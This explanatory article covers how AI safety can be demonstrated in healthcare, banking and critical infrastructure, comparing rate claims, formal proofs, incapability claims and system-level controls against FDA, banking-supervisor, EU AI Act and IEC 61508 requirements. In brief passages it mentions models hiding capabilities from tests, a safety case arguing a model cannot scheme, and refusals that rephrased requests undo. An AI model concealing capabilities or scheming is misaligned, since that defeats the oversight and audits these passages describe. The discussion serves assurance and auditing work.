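# Statistical safety guarantees and provable system properties in regulated AI

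## What it means to ask for proof that an AI system is safe

Statistical guarantees and formal verification are two ways to support a claim that an artificial intelligence system will not cause harm. A statistical guarantee bounds how often the system fails, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions about the cases it will meet. Formal verification proves mathematically that the system meets a written specification for every input in a defined set. Both tests and proofs need a specification, which states exactly what the system must or must not do.

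Aviation has long had numerical limits on failure. A flight-control function may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation, as Levy and Perl (2026) recount in *Bounding the Black Box*. Regulators and auditors in healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure now want something comparable for AI. According to Levy and Perl, the main AI laws and frameworks require a demonstration of safety but specify neither an acceptable failure rate nor a way to check it. This leaves much room for confusion about what would count as proof.

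### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital installs an assistant with a large language model at its core, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The assistant reads a patient's record and drafts medication orders. A clinician checks the draft and signs it, and the order goes to the pharmacy or, for some drugs, to an infusion pump at the bedside. An auditor arrives with three questions:

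- (A) How often is a drafted dose wrong?
- (B) Can an order go out without a clinician's signature?
- (C) Can the model reveal one patient's data to another?

The hospital could have excellent evidence on one of these questions and none on the other two, partly because the questions concern different objects. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as user interfaces and content filters. The signature screen is part of the system, and the model receives no information about it unless someone describes it in the prompt.

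### Why an auditor cannot read the rule

In conventional dosing software, a programmer writes a line of code that stops any order above a maximum dose. An auditor can find that line and check that no path through the program bypasses it.

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes, so nobody writes a rule for what the finished network should do with a child's dose of paracetamol. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, states that general-purpose models have billions or trillions of these adjustable numbers. Information is spread across so many of them that researchers often cannot trace how a particular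 input led to a particular output.

The difficulty is that no identifiable part of the file of weights means "do not exceed the maximum dose", even though the supplier can open the file and could in principle repeat every multiplication with pencil and paper.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each unit kept only a few dozen connections. The researchers looked for the part of a model that closes quoted text in Python code, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. They found a tiny circuit whose steps a person can follow, almost like a line of code. It records which kind of mark opened the text, goes back past everything in between, and copies that kind to the end. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the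 network, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. But this rule is very simple, and the accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reports that keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

A supplier may reply that it has instructed the model never to reveal another patient's data. That instruction is more text for the network to process, and nothing in the network's computation guarantees that the output will follow it. Levy and Perl cite measurements in which leading language models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5 to 20 percent of the time after minor changes in syntax.

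All this complicates the usual way of arguing for safety, which is to make a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers base safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants on a full design specification. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), AI developers discover a system's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand.

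### Four kinds of claim

"The assistant is safe" can stand for at least four different claims.

| Kind of claim | Example | Effect of a single failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rate claim | A drafted dose is wrong less than once in 1,000 orders | None by itself, since the claim allows some failures |
| Claim about every input in a defined set | For every adult weight from 40 to 150 kg and every drug on a list, the dose calculator stays under the maximum | Refutes the claim |
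| Incapability claim | Nothing can make the model write out another patient's record | Refutes the claim |
| Whole-system claim | The model's output cannot reach the pump without a signature | Refutes the claim |

A rate claim may permit more harm than it seems to. If the assistant drafts 2,000 orders a day, "less than once in 1,000" still allows nearly two wrong doses a day, or about 700 a year. The evidence for such a claim is a sample of cases whose correct answers are reliably known, plus the statistics that turn a count of errors into a bound on the error rate. The bound applies to the population of cases that was sampled, so a bound based on adult surgical wards may stop holding when the children's ward starts using the assistant. Distribution shift is the statistical term for a difference between the cases a system met in testing and the cases it meets in use. *Science of Safe AI*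 (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, warns that in clinical work each new patient might lie outside the training data, and that probabilistic methods can miss rare events.

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. A statistical tool would then compute an upper bound on the true failure rate without access to the model's internals. Their method treats failures as natural, random occurrences and expressly excludes attackers, which matters a great deal for question C.

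Such a bound is more useful than a benchmark score, which is the result on a fixed set of test questions. *Controllable AI* (2026) argues that a developer can overfit or game a benchmark, while a certificate states the conditions under which it can fail. The article also describes its certificates as independent of any particular distribution of prompts. A rate estimated from sampled cases lacks that independence, and Levy and Perl concede that the reliability of statistical verification depends on the quality of the sampling.

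Formal verification is used to prove that a system has a property for every input in a defined set. The proof rules out any failure within that set but does not cover inputs outside it. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of small neural networks for preventing mid-air collisions between unmanned and other aircraft, which researchers have checked against exact safety properties. The *Singapore Consensus* describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, and judged in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced models. One obstacle is the size of these models, and another is the difficulty of specifying the property to be proved. A collision property can be written in terms of distances and angles, but nobody has a formula for "clinically wrong", and *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal tools often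 cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning.

Researchers can still prove some properties of parts of a language model. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studies small learned blocks that answer yes-or-no questions about two people by chaining together statements in a text. Measurements on texts up to size 1,000 do not show that a block is right at every size. For all 23 training runs that learned the task, the paper proves that the block never gives a false yes, however long the text. These proofs take the block's inputs as given, so how well the model reads the text must still be measured.

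Another block in the same work was right on all 3,000 random texts when the researchers let it run until it came to rest. In use, the model reads the answer earlier, and at that point the block was wrong on chains of four or more statements. The researchers discovered this when they attempted a proof. More test texts would not have revealed it, because the test checked the answer only after the block had come to rest.

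### One counterexample against any number of clean tests

Question C concerns a negative property, meaning that something is absent or never happens. A single transcript in which the assistant gives one patient another patient's diagnosis refutes "cannot reveal", but a million transcripts without a leak do not establish it. Suppose two models reply identically to every prompt in the test, but the second prints a stranger's record in response to one prompt that nobody tried. Their test results are the same, so the auditor cannot use them to determine which model the hospital has bought.

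Testing every possible input can be impractical even for a simple circuit. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) considered one that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each they would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra therefore concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". A language model that distinguishes 50,000 word fragments has far more possible inputs, with roughly 10<sup>47</sup> different prompts of only ten fragments each.

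Dijkstra's remedy was to argue from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. He wrote in *Structured programming* that proof of correctness "should depend only upon the program text". This is hard to do for a trained network, because its program text is the file of weights.

His slogan has an exception. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all, doing so is a proof. This may well be feasible for a signature screen with a handful of buttons and user roles, but not for a free-text box.

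Tests that find no leaks are still useful. If the testers draw their prompts at random from ordinary use, the results support the claim that leaks are rare in that kind of use. An auditor might accept that for some purposes. But the tests do not show that the system cannot leak, and someone trying to obtain another person's record will not choose prompts at random.

### Capability and permission

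A capability is anything a model can do given some input, tool or further training, whether or not it normally does it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capabilities from propensities, the behaviours a system tends to display in real use. If the auditor means "can" literally, Question C is about capability, whereas six months of hospital logs showing no problems are evidence about propensity.

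An incapability claim is therefore the hardest of the four to support, because it covers prompts that no one has thought of and tools that no one has yet connected. Testers approach it through elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full capability during a test. If they don't find the capability, the result is only as good as their elicitation. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that tests of behaviour can establish that a model draws some distinction but cannot establish that it lacks one, unless the testers assume that the model is not hiding what it can do. Developers still make incapability claims, and Google DeepMind has published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes that claim as drawing on tests with proxy tasks.

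A permission is an effect that the surrounding system allows the model's output to have, regardless of the model's capabilities. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can open a social media site and read the posts but is not authorised to publish any. They call the access itself an affordance. An auditor can use "permission" for both, since a missing connection and a missing authorisation each stop the output from having an effect.

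In the hospital, the model may be able to compose an order for a lethal dose of potassium. If the pump accepts only orders that carry a clinician's digital signature, and the model has no way to obtain the signing key, that order has no effect on the pump. A limit like this, enforced outside the model, is a system restriction. The evidence for it is ordinary engineering evidence about which programs can write to the pump's queue, who holds the keys, and what the pump does when the network drops. The auditor has to show only that the pump does nothing until someone signs, whatever the model outputs, rather than that the model's output is harmless for every input, so the proof does not depend on the model's weights.

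The protection is narrow, however. A signature requirement does nothing about a wrong dose that a tired clinician signs.

Writers of safety cases do not always distinguish between what a model is able to do and what it is permitted to do. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, use "capability-based" both for claims that rest on limits to tool access and for claims that rest on a model's refusal policies. These claims fail in different ways, because refusal is a model behaviour that a rephrased request may undo, whereas no prompt can create a missing tool connection.

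### What the auditor still has to specify

None of the three questions is a specification yet. The *Singapore Consensus* separates verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A correct proof that a system meets the wrong specification would satisfy verification but not validation, so the specification has to be written before anyone gathers evidence.

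Answering Question A requires a rate claim. The hospital has to define "wrong", which might mean any departure from what a panel of pharmacists would have written, or only a dose outside the safe range. It also has to say which wards and patients the rate covers, and whether a draft that omits a needed drug counts as an error.

Answering Question B requires a claim about the whole system. Someone must decide whether "go out" means reaching the pharmacy's queue or reaching the patient, and whether a clinician who approves forty drafts with one click has signed forty orders.

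Question C is harder to classify because the kind of claim it calls for depends on its wording. If it concerns the model, it calls for an incapability claim. If it concerns the assistant as installed, it may call for a whole-system claim about which records the software can open during a given conversation, though that would not cover anything the model had learned from patient records in training. The word "reveal" is also vague. It plainly covers copying a record word for word, but it might also cover giving a hint from which a visitor could work out that the man in the next bed has HIV.

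## What the rules in healthcare, banking and critical infrastructure ask for

The law mostly leaves a hospital to decide for itself what "wrong", "go out" and "reveal" mean. Legislators and supervisors in healthcare, banking and critical infrastructure have set general standards, such as "reasonable assurance" of safety or an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and have left companies to turn them into specifications. Among the main texts, only IEC 61508 sets firm failure rates, and that engineering standard is older than today's AI.

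### Healthcare: reasonable assurance, but only for devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its standard is a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under FDA regulations, a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. Valid evidence can come from controlled trials, well-documented case histories or significant experience with a marketed device.

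This is essentially a rate claim, with the benefits weighed against the failures. No fixed error rate separates safe software from unsafe software. Software that misses one stroke in twenty might be acceptable if doctors miss more without it, while a much lower error rate might be too high for software that benefits patients little.

Most makers of AI devices argue for this balance by comparing their device with one already on the market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most of these devices reached the market through 510(k), a route for moderate-risk products. The maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in its intended use, technological characteristics and test performance. If the older product misses 8 percent of fractures, a similar product with the same miss rate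 has a good case, and nobody needs to decide whether that rate is acceptable. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the de novo route instead. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must develop clinical evidence.

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, the first in 1995. Most are for radiology, cardiology and neurology. None appears to use generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. In March 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI's generative application for patients. That designation speeds up development and review but does not permit the application to be sold.

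So the hospital's assistant would be an unprecedented case if its maker sought authorisation for it as a device. The maker may not have to, because Congress has excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must, among other things, give its recommendations to a health professional and let that professional independently review the basis for them. *AI as health care*, a commentary by Scott, Prebula and Kontos from the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools that meet this description.

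The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that offers a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the new version, published in January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A drafted order with one drug and one dose could well fall under this policy.

The condition about independent review is hard to apply to a language model. A pharmacist can compare a drafted dose with the patient's weight and a dosing table, but cannot follow the computation that produced it, and any reasons the assistant prints are further output from the same network. Perhaps a check against the dosing table is enough, since it gives the clinician grounds for the dose that do not depend on the model. But then the clinician's check replaces evidence that the maker would otherwise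 have had to supply, and the FDA receives no answer to Question A. An assistant that sends orders directly to an infusion pump would probably count as a device, because it does more than make recommendations to a professional.

For software that does count as a device, the FDA expects more than the legal standard requires. Scott and colleagues describe guidance that encourages developers, and increasingly expects them, to validate performance across representative populations and to monitor it after sale. A maker can also agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for changing the device later. A 2022 law on devices that can connect to the internet addresses question C. The Congressional Research Service quotes its requirement that makers provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". Makers must also submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities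 after the device goes on sale, so Congress evidently did not expect them to prove that there were none.

Some people think this approach suits generative AI badly. One proposal would regulate such systems more like health care providers than devices. The Congressional Research Service mentions the idea without giving details, but it would presumably replace the review of a fixed product with something closer to licensing and supervision.

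### Banking: good practice that a bank may decline to follow

A bank that uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan can lose money if the model is wrong, and US supervisors call this model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

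The guidance divides validation, the work of checking a model, into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the design. The reviewer examines the assumptions, the choice of data and the tests that the developers ran.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

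The first part is hard to carry out in its traditional form for a neural network, because the network's weights do not correspond to an economic theory. The agencies allow for this by suggesting that, for some models, it may be more practical to use measures of interpretability, which relate a model's outputs to its inputs or internals, or to compare the model with other models.

Outcomes analysis supports a rate claim. Suppose a model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and 260 borrowers default, which is 30 percent more than predicted. The guidance refers to the bank's own "established performance thresholds" and gives no figure. A bank that had set its threshold at 25 percent would therefore have to consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model, while a bank with the same model and results but a 40 percent threshold would not.

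The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which requires the people checking a model to have the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Effective challenge affects how far an auditor can trust the evidence for any of the four kinds of claim about an AI system, though it does not correspond to any of them itself. A validation report from the team that built the model deserves less weight than the same report from someone with no financial stake in the launch.

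The agencies warn that "even with sound modeling practices and rigorous validation, material model risk can remain", and they do not present these practices as proof of safety. They also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits or closer monitoring until then. If an outside vendor withholds its code and data, the bank should still try to understand the model's design and check its results.

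SR 26-2 has little legal force. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner cannot criticize a bank merely for skipping outcomes analysis, but might act if the bank neglected its models so badly that its practices became unsafe.

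Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) because the agencies consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a credit-scoring network but not a language model that answers customers or moves money between accounts. It leaves banks to determine suitable controls for such tools through their general risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complained that this left bankers to sort out many of the problems by themselves. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds.

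The guidance's definition of "model" excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A hard cap on the size of a payment is such a rule, so the guidance does not cover the part of a payment system that an auditor could check most completely.

### "Super intelligence" and the bank examiner

In November 2026 the OCC addressed the systems that the April guidance had excluded. *Super Intelligence* (2026; Bulletin 2026-54) announced a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence". The bulletin uses that term as a new name for AI, rather than in its usual sense of AI far more capable than any human.

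The president replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in an executive order of 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The OCC says in a footnote that its term covers the technologies that US law had defined as artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". An ordinary fraud-detection program therefore counts as super intelligence, although the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

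The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests classifying a system by those consequences, by how much authority the bank has given it, and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

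Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework in more detail. Before deployment, a bank may write down what the system is and is not for, who may start it, which data it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the "attack surface", the set of places where an attacker could get in. It may require a person to approve each action beforehand, or have someone watch the system with the authority and practical ability to intervene. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance.

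Most of this concerns whole-system claims. An examiner using the framework would ask what the payment agent can access and whether the approval step works. The framework also addresses how often the model is wrong, under testing and monitoring, but its assurance heading covers evidence that the *controls* continue to operate effectively.

Even so, the framework uses "may" throughout. Morrison Foerster note that it creates no supervisory expectations for banks and no enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks are bound instead by the older, much more general duty to operate safely, soundly and within the law. A sensible bank will probably read the framework anyway, since it shows what an examiner is likely to ask.

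### Critical infrastructure: the EU's rules for high-risk AI

Unlike the US banking texts, the European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes assessing a person's credit and safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It can also be high-risk under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, for example when it is a safety component of a machine or a medical device. The Act therefore applies to some systems in all three sectors.

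In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law to clarify what a safety component is. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The provider, usually the developer, determines the intended purpose. A network that monitors the pressure in a gas main and closes a valve when a rupture seems likely qualifies because it has a safety function. A network that schedules a utility's pumps to save electricity does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception limits how much providers could gain by describing a product as a mere optimiser.

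Three articles contain most of what an auditor would want to see.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life so that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This is a rate claim, and an auditor can hold the provider to it because the provider must set the threshold before the test. But the Act does not specify the threshold, so the provider of the gas-main network could choose one missed rupture in 100 or one in 10,000, and would have to defend that choice.

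Article 14 covers human oversight and calls for a claim about the whole system. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist trusting it too much, override its output and stop it safely. An auditor can test whether the stop procedure works. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so the hospital's rule that no order goes out without a signature is stricter than the Act.

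Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Robustness means continuing to work despite errors and faults. Under the same article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure these levels. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The word "appropriate" makes it difficult to write a test plan because it doesn't set a pass mark.

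Technical standards were supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late. The European Union cites that delay as one reason for the July changes, which postponed Articles 9, 14 and 15 without changing their text. Under the amended *Article 113*, the high-risk requirements apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the 2027 date covers critical infrastructure and credit assessment, and the 2028 date covers AI embedded in products such as medical devices and machinery.

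Systems already in service get more time or an exemption. If a private utility's network is on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A regulator who inspects a privately run water company in 2029 may therefore find an older system to which none of the three articles applies.

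Under the July regulation, a system that meets the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, if certain conditions are met. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough to limit the AI Act's requirements. The list of evidence required for medical devices is not yet final.

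### The failure rates in IEC 61508

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for pipelines and chemical plants are used to working with numerical safety targets. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, each with a target range for dangerous failures. If the safety function is needed at most once a year, the target is the average probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often or works continuously, the target is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

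| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

At level 3, a continuously operating function may fail dangerously no more than about once in 1,100 years of operation. An engineer chooses the level based on the danger involved and the plant's other protections.

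These claims are about the failure rate of a whole safety function. For the gas main, that includes the pressure sensor, the program that decides when to close the valve, and the valve itself. If the valve stuck one time in 50, the safety function could not reach level 2 even with a perfect program.

IEC 61508 does not, however, offer a ready-made way to certify a neural network. Its calculations deal with random hardware failures, such as a worn valve or a burnt-out circuit, whereas a software fault produces the same mistake every time the same input arrives in the same state. The standard therefore prescribes methods for developing and checking software, which become stricter at higher levels. Formal proof is one of these methods, recommended at the upper levels and "highly" recommended at level 4. These methods depend on engineers being able to trace the program back to its specification,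 which they cannot do with a trained network. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it at level 2 and above.

The standard is also voluntary in itself. It becomes binding when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

### Does any text demand proof of absence?

None of these texts requires anyone to prove that a model cannot do something. Three provisions come close, and one of them contains the word "absence".

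The FDA's definition of safety requires evidence that demonstrates "the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury". Because this rules out only unreasonable risk, a device that sometimes injures people can meet the standard if its benefits justify the risk.

Article 14 of the AI Act sets a more absolute requirement for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Like the hospital's rule about signatures, this is a negative property of the whole system, and it does not require the model to produce fewer false matches.

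The nearest wording about what an AI system produces is in a part of Article 5 that the July regulation added and that has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and material showing child sexual abuse. Providers may not market a system intended to produce such material. They also may not market one that produces it as a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it.

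Under the European Union's preamble, safeguards can "reliably prevent" such material without eliminating it entirely. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the safeguards without significant technical modification. It must also correct misuse that people observe or report, a duty that would be unnecessary if prevention had to be perfect. The preamble adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, so a provider can comply with a model that retains this capability if the safeguards around it are good enough. Nobody yet knows how much reduction is "sufficient", because courts have not had time to decide.

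A regulator who wants proof that a hospital's model cannot reveal a patient's record is asking for more than any of the texts on safety requires. In most cases the law would accept evidence that failures are rare enough, or that the surrounding controls work. European data protection authorities come close to demanding such proof when a developer claims that a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

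| Sector | Text | Evidence asked for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | FDA device rules | Benefits that outweigh risks; for most AI devices, equivalence to a product already on sale | Binding on device makers; some decision-support software is exempt |
| Banking | SR 26-2 | Conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge | Guidance without penalties of its own; excludes generative and agentic AI |
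| Banking | OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Controls that suit the consequences of failure, and signs that they still work | A resource for examiners; creates no expectations for banks |
| Critical infrastructure, credit assessment, medical devices | EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Acceptable remaining risk, tests against thresholds fixed beforehand, human oversight, "appropriate" accuracy | Binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
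| Critical infrastructure | IEC 61508 | A numerical target for dangerous failures, plus prescribed methods for software | Voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it |

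## Written policies and records as evidence

The hospital's auditor will probably start with the policy on AI-drafted orders, the minutes of the committee that approved the assistant, the supplier's test reports, and a list of software updates. The auditor can learn from these documents who is responsible for the assistant, what the hospital meant it to do, which tests were run, and what has changed since.

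Written policies and records are the only source for some of these facts. Experiments on the model would not reveal that the hospital bought it for adult wards only, or that the chief pharmacist has the authority to switch it off. A signed statement is close to conclusive evidence of whether a named person accepted responsibility, but it shows only what the signer claims about whether unsigned orders reach the pharmacy.

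*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the material a reviewer might use into four tiers. The paper covers whether developers of the most advanced models follow their own published safety rules, but the tiers apply equally well to a hospital.

| Tier | Examples | What a reviewer can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
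| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements | Who is responsible and what the organisation intends | Little sign of actual compliance |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Whether a process or control exists | Misses unwritten habits |
| Operational | Staff interviews, following a task from start to finish | Whether people follow the process in daily work | Takes a lot of staff time |
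| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the safeguards are in place and work | Needs expertise and sensitive access |

Policies and minutes belong mostly to the top two rows. They take little effort to assemble and expose few secrets. They can also become less informative once staff know that outsiders will read them, since staff may censor themselves or move awkward discussions to unrecorded channels.

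### From a rule to a working control

Suppose the auditor asks the hospital to show that an order cannot go out without a clinician's signature, and the hospital replies that its policy forbids it. The policy covers what people ought to do, and it takes several more steps to show that an unsigned order cannot go out.

1. The policy is a rule. The hospital can discipline a nurse who breaks it, but ordering software that nobody has set up to check for signatures will pass on an unsigned order regardless.
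2. A control enforces the rule. Here it might be a check in the pharmacy's software that rejects any order without a valid signature.
3. The control has to cover every route. If the hospital keeps an emergency screen for days when the main system is down, and orders from that screen skip the check, then unsigned orders can still go out.
4. A test shows the control working. On Tuesday the auditor submits an unsigned order and the software rejects it. The auditor now knows that one route was closed on Tuesday, with Tuesday's settings. An update on Thursday could open it again.

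In 2012 and 2013, the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas told the government that someone had stolen a laptop and that two USB drives were missing. The three devices were unencrypted and held health information on more than 34,000 people, according to Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Vacates $4.3M in HIPAA Civil Penalties*. Employees had to accept a written rule that such data on portable devices "must be encrypted". Mondaq's *Fines for HIPAA Security Rule violations found unjustified by Fifth Circuit* adds that the hospital had given them a device for doing the encryption. But evidently nothing stopped someone from saving unencrypted patient data on these three devices.

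The US Department of Health and Human Services fined M.D. Anderson Cancer Center $4,348,000, but a federal appeals court set the fine aside (Justia, *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. United States Department*, 2021). The regulation required "a mechanism" for encryption, and the court held that three unencrypted devices did not prove that the hospital had none. In the court's view, the encryption standard did not cover whether the hospital had enforced its mechanisms rigorously enough.

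The department has since worried that such rulings let a safeguard count "without regard for the effectiveness of the implementation", as quoted in Manatt's *Your IT Security Budget May Need to Increase*. The department has proposed a rule that would require regular, documented reviews, monitoring and testing. According to HHS, the old rule was still in effect as of May 2026.

### Design and operation

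Financial auditors distinguish two properties of a control under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting. A control has *design effectiveness* if it would prevent or detect serious errors and fraud when operated as prescribed by competent people with the right authority. It has *operating effectiveness* if it is working as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence.

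The emergency screen is a design flaw because it lets unsigned orders go out even when the signature check works perfectly. If a doctor shares a password with the ward clerk, the failure is in how the system is operated, though the design may be sound, because the person signing has no authority to sign.

The standard also ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily give. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking staff is not enough by itself to conclude that a control is effective. Inspecting documents can give more evidence than observation because the useful documents here are the records that a control leaves each time it operates, such as a log of signatures. An auditor could not learn from a copy of the policy whether anyone had signed.

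Testing over a longer period gives more evidence. In six months the hospital's assistant drafts about 360,000 orders, and the auditor can use a computer to match every order that reached the pharmacy with a signature. Starting from the pharmacy's list rather than the assistant's log matters because an order that bypassed the signature screen might never have appeared in the log.

If three orders have no signature, the control could still pass under the accounting standard, which accepts that internal control cannot give absolute assurance and does not require each control to work without deviation. But each of those orders disproves the claim that an unsigned order cannot go out. If every order has a signature, the auditor knows only that none went out unsigned in those six months, assuming the pharmacy's list is complete. To conclude that none *could* have, the auditor needs to examine the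 design and account for every route into the pharmacy's queue.

Records of operation also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an advanced AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change their habits. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model, last month's error rate for drafted doses was measured on a different model, but last month's test of the signature check may still hold if the ordering software hasn't changed. The auditor needs the list of updates to tell these cases apart.

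### A sealed test environment that was open

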